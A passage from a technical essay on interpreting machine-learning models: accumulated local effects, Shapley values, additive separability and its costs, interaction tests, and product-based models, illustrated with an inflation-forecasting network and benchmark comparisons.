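Regional methods such as REPID and GADGET, which Heiß and colleagues mention, divide the data into regions where an input's effect is more uniform and report the effect separately in each. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs, splitting the data at x₂ = 0 gives the plot for x₁ a slope of about 0.8 where x₂ is positive and −0.8 where it is negative. This corrects the impression that x₁ has no effect, but the true slope still varies with x₂ within each region. Each region also has fewer observations, and a region with high x₂ can still contain no observations with low x₁.

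A two-input plot shows the average forecast as a surface over a pair of inputs. For f = x₁x₂, the surface is the function itself, but a two-input plot can hide an interaction among three or more inputs. In Liu and Hiabu's example, the surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat because the remaining factor, 1 + x₃, averages zero. The surface for x₁ and x₃ is −x₁²(1 + x₃), which reveals the effect of x₁. The reader therefore has to look at the right pair out of what may be thousands.

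### Accumulated local effects

A simple way to avoid impossible combinations is to average only over observations in which x₁ is already close to the value of interest. Apley calls the result a marginal plot and shows that it mixes in the effects of correlated inputs. For the function x₁ + x₃ with a correlation of 0.99, the plot for x₁ has a slope of 1.99, because x₃ rises with x₁. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note more generally that conditioning on the other inputs changes a method's interpretation.

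Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed in 2016 and published with Zhu in 2020, average changes in the forecast instead of forecasts:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals.
2. For each observation in an interval, calculate the forecast with x₁ at the upper end, subtract the forecast with x₁ at the lower end, and keep the other inputs fixed.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
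4. Add up the averages from left to right and shift the curve so that it averages zero.

For x₁ + x₃, the price term cancels in every subtraction, so the curve has the correct slope of 1. In the seven-month example, with interval boundaries at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, every difference is 1 for both models, so their curves are identical. But the intervals must be narrow enough: if one ran from 0 to 1, the month with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 2 would move to x₁ = 0, where the extra unit in model 2 switches on.

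In all 50 of Apley's neural network simulations, the ALE curves were close to the true effects. The data were therefore sufficient to separate the two inputs, and the errors in the partial dependence curves came from predictions away from the diagonal. In the gradient boosting test by Heiß and colleagues, the error for x₁ was 0.016 with ALE and 0.28 with partial dependence.

Those two errors are measured from different true curves. For the function x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, the local effect of x₁ is 1 + x₂. Partial dependence averages this effect over all values of x₂, which gives a slope of 1. ALE averages it over the values of x₂ that occur with each x₁, which gives a slope of 1 + 0.9x₁, so the true ALE curve is a parabola that falls where x₁ is below about −1.1. Both curves describe the function correctly, but a user who switches from one method to the other is estimating a different quantity.

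ALE can't prevent cancellation either. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs and correlation ρ, the local effect of x₁ averages ρx₁, so the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley's 2016 draft gives twice this curve, which doesn't match its own definition.) The ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence plot when the inputs are independent, but when they are correlated it is a parabola whose size depends on the correlation as well as the model. Apley considers it unclear whether the ALE curve or the partial dependence plot is more meaningful here, and advises against reading either without also looking at the interaction.

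For a plot with 50 points, ALE needs one twenty-fifth as many predictions as partial dependence, but it needs more data. Heiß and colleagues show that its sampling error depends on the number of observations per interval. In their test, the ALE error rose from 0.016 to 0.047 when they trained on four fifths of the data and calculated the curve from the other fifth. Dividing 234 quarters into 40 intervals would leave only about six observations in each. Caicedo and colleagues add that numerical errors build up as the differences are summed, and that the curve doesn't naturally extend beyond the observed range.

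*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) keeps ALE's intervals but estimates each local slope from the corners of a small cube around the observation instead of from two points. In the paper's simulations, this was more accurate than ALE, especially when the inputs were highly correlated. But a cube in p dimensions has 2ᵖ corners, so the basic version is computationally infeasible for a model with 200 inputs.

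The benefits of ALE on real data are less clear. Selbæk and Hammer compared the methods on 13 data sets, with four kinds of model for each. The summed curves had an average R² of 0.713 with ALE and 0.702 with partial dependence, a difference that could easily be chance. For dense networks, both reached 0.816 after rescaling. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE does better because it avoids extrapolation but does worse where inputs interact, though their experiments do not separate these two effects.

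ALE is also awkward for the user's question about the labour market as a whole. The 30 single-input curves add up to the group's contribution only if the labour series don't interact with one another. Apley defines joint effects for any number of inputs, but the joint term for all 30 would need 2³⁰ (about a billion) predictions per observation. Partial dependence on the whole group needs 234 × 234 = 54,756 predictions in total to cover every quarter in the sample.

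### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid flat average curves by giving each input a number for each forecast. That number includes an equal share of every interaction the input takes part in. If an input has no interactions, its Shapley value equals its centred partial dependence.

Selbæk and Hammer turned Shapley values into curves by averaging them within intervals of each input. On the 13 real data sets, the summed curves had an R² of 0.798, compared with 0.702 for partial dependence. Most of that gap came from the size of the curves, since rescaling them narrowed it to 0.823 versus 0.805. In simulations with independent inputs, the Shapley curves did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the theorem about the best additive approximation implies.

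A single Shapley value can also be zero for an input that matters, as Liu and Hiabu point out. Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent inputs that average zero. The Shapley value of x₁ is its own effect plus half of the interaction:

```
x₁ + x₁x₂/2
```

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the value is 1 − 1 = 0. But with x₂ at −2, the forecast is −x₁ − 2, so raising x₁ by one unit lowers the forecast by one point. The value is zero because x₁ contributes 1 to the forecast on its own and −2 through the interaction, and half of the interaction exactly offsets the first effect.

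Shapley values for whole groups can cancel in the same way if the groups interact. In a network with separate branches, the groups don't interact, so the labour market's Shapley value is its sub-output minus that sub-output's average. It is zero only in months when the sub-output equals its average.

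## What separability costs and how to tell whether it holds

A model with separate branches cannot represent interactions between groups, even when those groups interact in the economy. For example, if a tight labour market adds more to inflation when energy is expensive, the sum of a labour part and an energy part cannot capture that dependence, however large the branches are.

To measure the loss, let a be labour-market tightness and b energy prices. Each is 1 (high) or −1 (low) with equal probability, independently of the other. Let y = a + b + ab be inflation's deviation from its average.

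| a | b | y | Best sum, a + b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

No other sum does better, because ab is uncorrelated with any function of a alone or of b alone. Each of the three terms in y has a variance of 1, so the best sum leaves one third of y's variance unexplained, even with more data.

Correlation between the inputs makes the average loss smaller but concentrates it in a few months. If a and b have a correlation of 0.8, they agree 90% of the time. The best sum is then a + b + 0.8, which leaves only one eleventh of the variance unexplained. Its error is 0.2 when the inputs agree and −1.8 when they differ. This model could forecast well for years and then make a large error in a month with a tight labour market and cheap energy.

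### The loss depends on the grouping

*Function Trees* (2024) gives the general rule that if no input in a group interacts with any input outside it, the function is additive in that group. We can then study the group's effect separately, even if inputs inside the group interact with each other.

Wages show how much the choice of groups can matter, since a modeller could reasonably put them with either the labour market or prices. Let v be vacancies, w wages and e energy prices, again independent and equal to 1 or −1, and let

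```
y = v + w + e + vw + 2we
```

The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8.

| Groups | Interactions lost | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| {v, w} and {e} | 2we | 50% |
| {v} and {w, e} | vw | 12.5% |
| {v}, {w} and {e} | vw and 2we | 62.5% |

In the hemisphere neural network, the 72 activity series can interact with one another because they share a branch, but not with prices.

### Why a wrong restriction can improve forecasts

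Leaving out a real interaction adds bias, an error that more data does not remove, but including it adds variance because the model has to estimate it from noisy data.

Suppose there are ten labour-market inputs and ten price inputs, each independently 1 or −1. Each of the 100 products of a labour input and a price input affects inflation with a coefficient of 0.05. Together these products contribute 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the variance of inflation, which a separated model cannot explain. A regression that includes them has to estimate 100 more coefficients. If the noise has a variance of 1, each extra coefficient adds at least 1/n to the expected squared error, where n is the number of observations.

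With 234 quarters, the extra estimation error is more than 0.4, so the separated model forecasts better even though it wrongly omits the interactions. With 1,000 quarters, the extra error falls to about 0.1, and the model with interactions forecasts better. In the HNN's data, pairing each of the 72 activity series with each of the 27 price and expectations series gives 1,944 possible interactions. Early stopping would limit the damage from estimating so many, but it would also shrink the estimates of the real ones.

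Restricting interactions more generally can reduce the amount of data needed. Park and colleagues show in *SCAN* that, for functions with bounded slopes, the expected squared error can shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the largest number of inputs in any one term. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as much data if d is 1, 100 times as much if d is 2, and a million times as much if d is 10. The total number of inputs doesn't affect this rate. But a branch with 72 series could have a d of 72, so separating the groups isn't enough unless the function inside each branch is also much simpler than the worst case.

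Published comparisons are broadly consistent with this trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 data sets. Neither was consistently more accurate. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and those with more predictors, though their advantage narrowed over time. Additive models remained competitive on smaller data sets. Many of the papers gave incomplete details of their networks, some of which may have been poorly tuned.

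### What a win over a dense network shows

Goulet Coulombe proposes testing the HNN's restrictions implicitly, by fitting a dense network to the same data and comparing how well the two predict observations that neither was trained on. If the restrictions reduce variance much more than they add bias, the HNN should predict better.

This is a good test of which model to use for forecasting, but better forecasts from the separated model don't show that the economy is separable. In the example with 100 products, the separated model forecasts better with 234 observations and worse with 1,000, although the true function is the same.

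The dense network may also score lower for reasons unrelated to the groups. Madelon, an artificial data set, has 500 inputs, most of them pure noise, and its outcome depends on interactions among several inputs at once. In tests by Park and colleagues, a dense network had an AUC of 0.605 on Madelon. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with a curve for each input and a surface for selected pairs, reached 0.818. Boosted trees, which can also represent interactions among three or more inputs, reached 0.894, so those interactions probably matter here. The dense network probably did poorly because it couldn't ignore the noise inputs.

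A loss for the separated model would be just as hard to interpret, because its branches might be too small or poorly trained.

The comparison is even weaker when there are few forecasts. Suppose two models have learned their functions perfectly, one with the 100 products and one without. The true difference in their mean squared errors is 0.25, but an estimate from fifty independent forecasts has a standard error of about 0.15. The HNN's forecast comparison had about fifty quarters outside 2020, so it could easily have missed an interaction of this size.

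### Adding a branch for both groups

A sharper test changes only the part of the model in question. The modeller adds one branch that takes both groups as inputs:

```
separated:   g(A) + h(B)
extended:    g(A) + h(B) + k(A, B)
```

If k improves predictions on held-out data, the groups probably interact. For y = a + b + ab with a noise variance of 1, adding k would lower the mean squared error from 2 to 1, given a large sample. Goulet Coulombe describes adding hemispheres to the HNN as trivial, so the test would be easy to set up.

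Adding k can reduce the error even when there is no interaction, because k can also learn functions of A alone or B alone. For example, if g is too small to capture how vacancies affect inflation, k may learn the rest of that effect. The modeller should therefore also train a model that has two extra branches in place of k, one for each group, that together are as large as k. If k reduces the error more than these two branches do, the difference is better evidence of an interaction.

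To judge whether that difference is larger than chance would produce, the modeller can shuffle the fitted separated model's errors (in blocks, for quarterly data) and add them back to its predictions. This creates artificial outcomes with no interaction between the groups. If the modeller repeats the whole test on 100 such data sets and only two give a difference at least as large, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original result.

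Once k is in the model, g and h are identified only with extra constraints, such as those of functional ANOVA. If adding k brings no useful gain, the modeller can drop it and return to the separated model.

Statisticians have developed formal tests of the same kind. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) first fits an additive model that uses only some of the inputs, then tests whether the data justify adding an interaction. Its p-values account for using the same data to determine the additive model. The paper also suggests testing several interactions jointly, which would suit the question of whether two groups interact. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a 2022 method, a cross-validated ensemble of kernels, designed to test for nonlinear interactions between groups of variables.

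A test may find no interaction because there is too little data. No test of this kind can detect an interaction that appears only in combinations of inputs missing from the data, such as a tight labour market with collapsing energy prices.

### Accuracy on real data

Neural additive models, which have one input per branch, are a useful starting point because they exclude every interaction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, compared one with boosted trees (XGBoost) and with a Bayesian neural network that can mix all its inputs. They also tested their own model, Bayesian-TPNN, which learns during training which inputs to combine in each term. Four of their eight data sets show the range of results, averaged over five random splits:

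| Data set and measure | Neural additive model | Bayesian-TPNN | XGBoost | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, error | 2.062 | 2.053 | 2.157 | 2.081 |
| Boston house prices, error | 3.832 | 3.654 | 4.130 | 4.277 |
| Servo, error | 0.802 | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.301 |
| Madelon, AUC | 0.644 | 0.854 | 0.884 | 0.650 |

On the first two data sets, the neural additive model did slightly better than the two black-box models, though the differences were within the standard errors. On Servo, its error was more than twice theirs. Bayesian-TPNN removed most of that extra error, and its second most important term for Servo combines four inputs. Its most important term for Madelon also combines four inputs. The loss of accuracy from excluding interactions therefore ranges from none to very large, depending on the data.

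Bayesian-TPNN searches at random for useful combinations of inputs. When there are many inputs, this search often performs poorly unless it starts from importance scores computed with another model, such as XGBoost. Correlated inputs can make those scores unreliable, as the section on importance scores showed.

SCAN avoids the random search. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of single-input functions and passes it through an S-shaped curve. Training pushes most of the weights towards zero, and the method then removes any weight of 0.01 or less. Park and colleagues averaged results over ten random splits of nine data sets:

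| Data set | SCAN | EBM | Dense network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Error (lower is better)* | | | | |
| California housing | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.452 |
| Wine | 0.690 | 0.663 | 0.696 | 0.635 |
| Microsoft | 0.744 | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.712 |
| Yahoo | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| *AUC (higher is better)* | | | | |
| Churn | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| Letter | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
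| Credit | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.983 |
| Dry bean | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Madelon | 0.895 | 0.818 | 0.605 | 0.894 |

Even though EBM limits each term to two inputs, it did better than the dense network on five of the nine data sets. On the four regression tasks, EBM's errors were 4% to 7% higher than XGBoost's, and SCAN's were 4% to 9% higher. SCAN roughly matched XGBoost on the classification tasks.

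These comparisons come from people testing their own methods. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent comparison of 16 models, including EBM, on 51 data sets. It rates them with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for every loss. With tuning and averaging over several settings, EBM scored 1292, XGBoost 1446, LightGBM (another boosted-tree method) 1532, and RealMLP (an improved dense network) 1569.

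By these ratings, LightGBM would beat EBM on about four data sets in five, and RealMLP would beat EBM slightly more often. Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much, so these ratings are compatible with the small differences in the previous table. But RealMLP's strong result suggests that the dense network in that table was a weak baseline. Goulet Coulombe's test would have the same problem if its dense network were poorly tuned.

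The gap to the best black-box models has probably grown since then. Tabular foundation models, which train on many tables before making predictions for a new one, now do very well on the same 51 data sets. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, has a win rate of 94.6% without tuning in a leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026).

This evidence is only a limited guide to the inflation example. TabArena excludes time series and data sets with fewer than 500 training examples, whereas the HNN has 234 quarters of data, and a restriction is more likely to help with so little data. The comparisons also don't include a model with groups chosen in advance, which could lose much less accuracy than a neural additive model if the important interactions fall inside the groups.

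### Keeping selected interactions

A modeller who finds an interaction between groups can keep the separate branches and add a few terms for specific combinations, such as vacancies with energy prices, rather than return to a dense network. The user then gets a labour-market contribution, a price contribution and a short list of joint effects. Dividing the joint effects between the groups still requires a rule, but the user can see how large they are.

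Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019), in *The Partial Response Network*, used a dense network to choose the terms. Their method has four main steps:

1. Train a dense network to classify cases, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of uninformative inputs.
2. Vary one or two inputs at a time, hold the others at their medians, and record how the output changes. For each pair, subtract the two single-input effects.
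3. Use the LASSO to select the one-input and two-input terms that best predict the outcome.
4. Build a branched network with only those terms, copy the weights from the dense network, and continue training.

The last step, further training, lets the copied terms adjust to the absence of the larger interactions and irrelevant inputs that the original network contained.

On five medical, credit and radar data sets, the branched network was about as accurate as the dense one. Lisboa and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between methods on any of the data sets, and the test sets were small. The largest difference was on the radar data, where the AUC rose from 0.946 with the dense network to 0.981 with the branched one. Lower variance is a plausible explanation, because that data set had only 200 training examples.

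They describe the extracted terms as orthogonal, but terms calculated at a fixed point aren't always orthogonal. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, holding inputs at their median of zero splits the function x₂ + x₁²x₂ into the terms x₂ and x₁²x₂, which are positively correlated. The terms still add up to the original function, but whether part of an effect appears in the single-input term or the pair term can depend on where the other inputs are held.

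A model that selects its own interactions can also reveal groups. Park and colleagues trained SCAN to predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate a patient's breast cancer, using 12,502 gene measurements from 306 patients. The fitted model kept 53 genes. It has a curve for each gene, plus terms for seven pairs and one combination of three. These interactions connect 12 genes in five clusters, and the other 41 don't interact. By the rule in *Function Trees*, the model is therefore additively separable into 46 groups, none of which the modellers specified.

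On a separate set of 182 patients from the same study, SCAN's AUC was 0.726 and EBM's was 0.714, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02 across training runs. With so many genes and so few patients, another sample could well produce different gene groups. The 46 groups also have no names, unlike the HNN's groups, which come from economic theory.

### Adding up products

The other option is to multiply functions of single inputs and add up the products. This can be compact when interactions are strong. The first example in this section needs only one product and a constant:

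```
a + b + ab = (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1
```

Tensor Separation Learning, the method by Liu and Hiabu that an earlier section introduced for its partial dependence plots, builds such a model in stages. Each stage is one product of positive functions minus another, and the fitting works as follows:

1. Start with both products constant.
2. Choose an input and a point at which to split its range. On each side of the split, multiply each product's factor for that input by a new positive number, chosen by least squares with a penalty on large changes. Use the split that reduces the penalised error most, and repeat.
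3. Do this on several random resamples of the data, discard versions that differ too much from a typical one, and average the rest.
4. Refit the overall size of every product so far by least squares. Fit the next stage to the errors that remain.

Liu and Hiabu tested the method on 27 regression data sets, using one random split for each. Among the models they class as interpretable, it ranked first on five data sets and in the top three on 17. EBM also ranked first on five, and an older method based on sums of products ranked first on 13. The main results table shows only ten of the data sets, which they chose to represent strong, average and weak results for the new method.

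The largest gain was on data about social mobility, which are known to have a multiplicative structure. With up to ten stages, the new method's error was 9.48, compared with 20.21 for EBM and 17.65 for XGBoost. The older product method did better, at 7.73. EBM did better than the new method on data about toxicity to fish, with an error of 0.947 compared with 1.114. Liu and Hiabu regard EBM as the stronger choice when a problem is mostly additive.

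The paper names non-identifiability as the method's main limitation. Different random seeds can produce different factors but similar predictions, and the averaging step can have high variance. The paper's theory shows how well a sum of products can approximate certain smooth functions, but not how quickly the method learns them from data.

Models with more stages are also harder to read. Each stage has two products, and each product has one curve per input, so a model with eight inputs has 32 curves after two stages and 160 after ten. On California house prices, allowing up to ten stages instead of two reduced the error from about $54,600 to $49,400. EBM, an additive model with pairwise terms, had an error of about $48,900, so the extra curves did not make the model more accurate than EBM on this dataset. Halving the theoretical bound on the approximation error also takes four times as many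 steps, each of which adds a product.

Even two stages can be hard to read separately. In the housing model, the first stage has high values at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. It multiplies the longitude and latitude values, so it also predicts high prices where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area, which is inland desert. The second stage subtracts the excess, so a reader who looked only at the first stage would greatly overestimate prices there.

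In the inflation example, a single product still gives the labour market's effect as a percentage. With several products, the percentage can differ between them, and some are subtracted. The labour market's effect in percentage points then depends on prices again, so the user has to choose a price level or a rule for averaging over price levels, as with a dense network.
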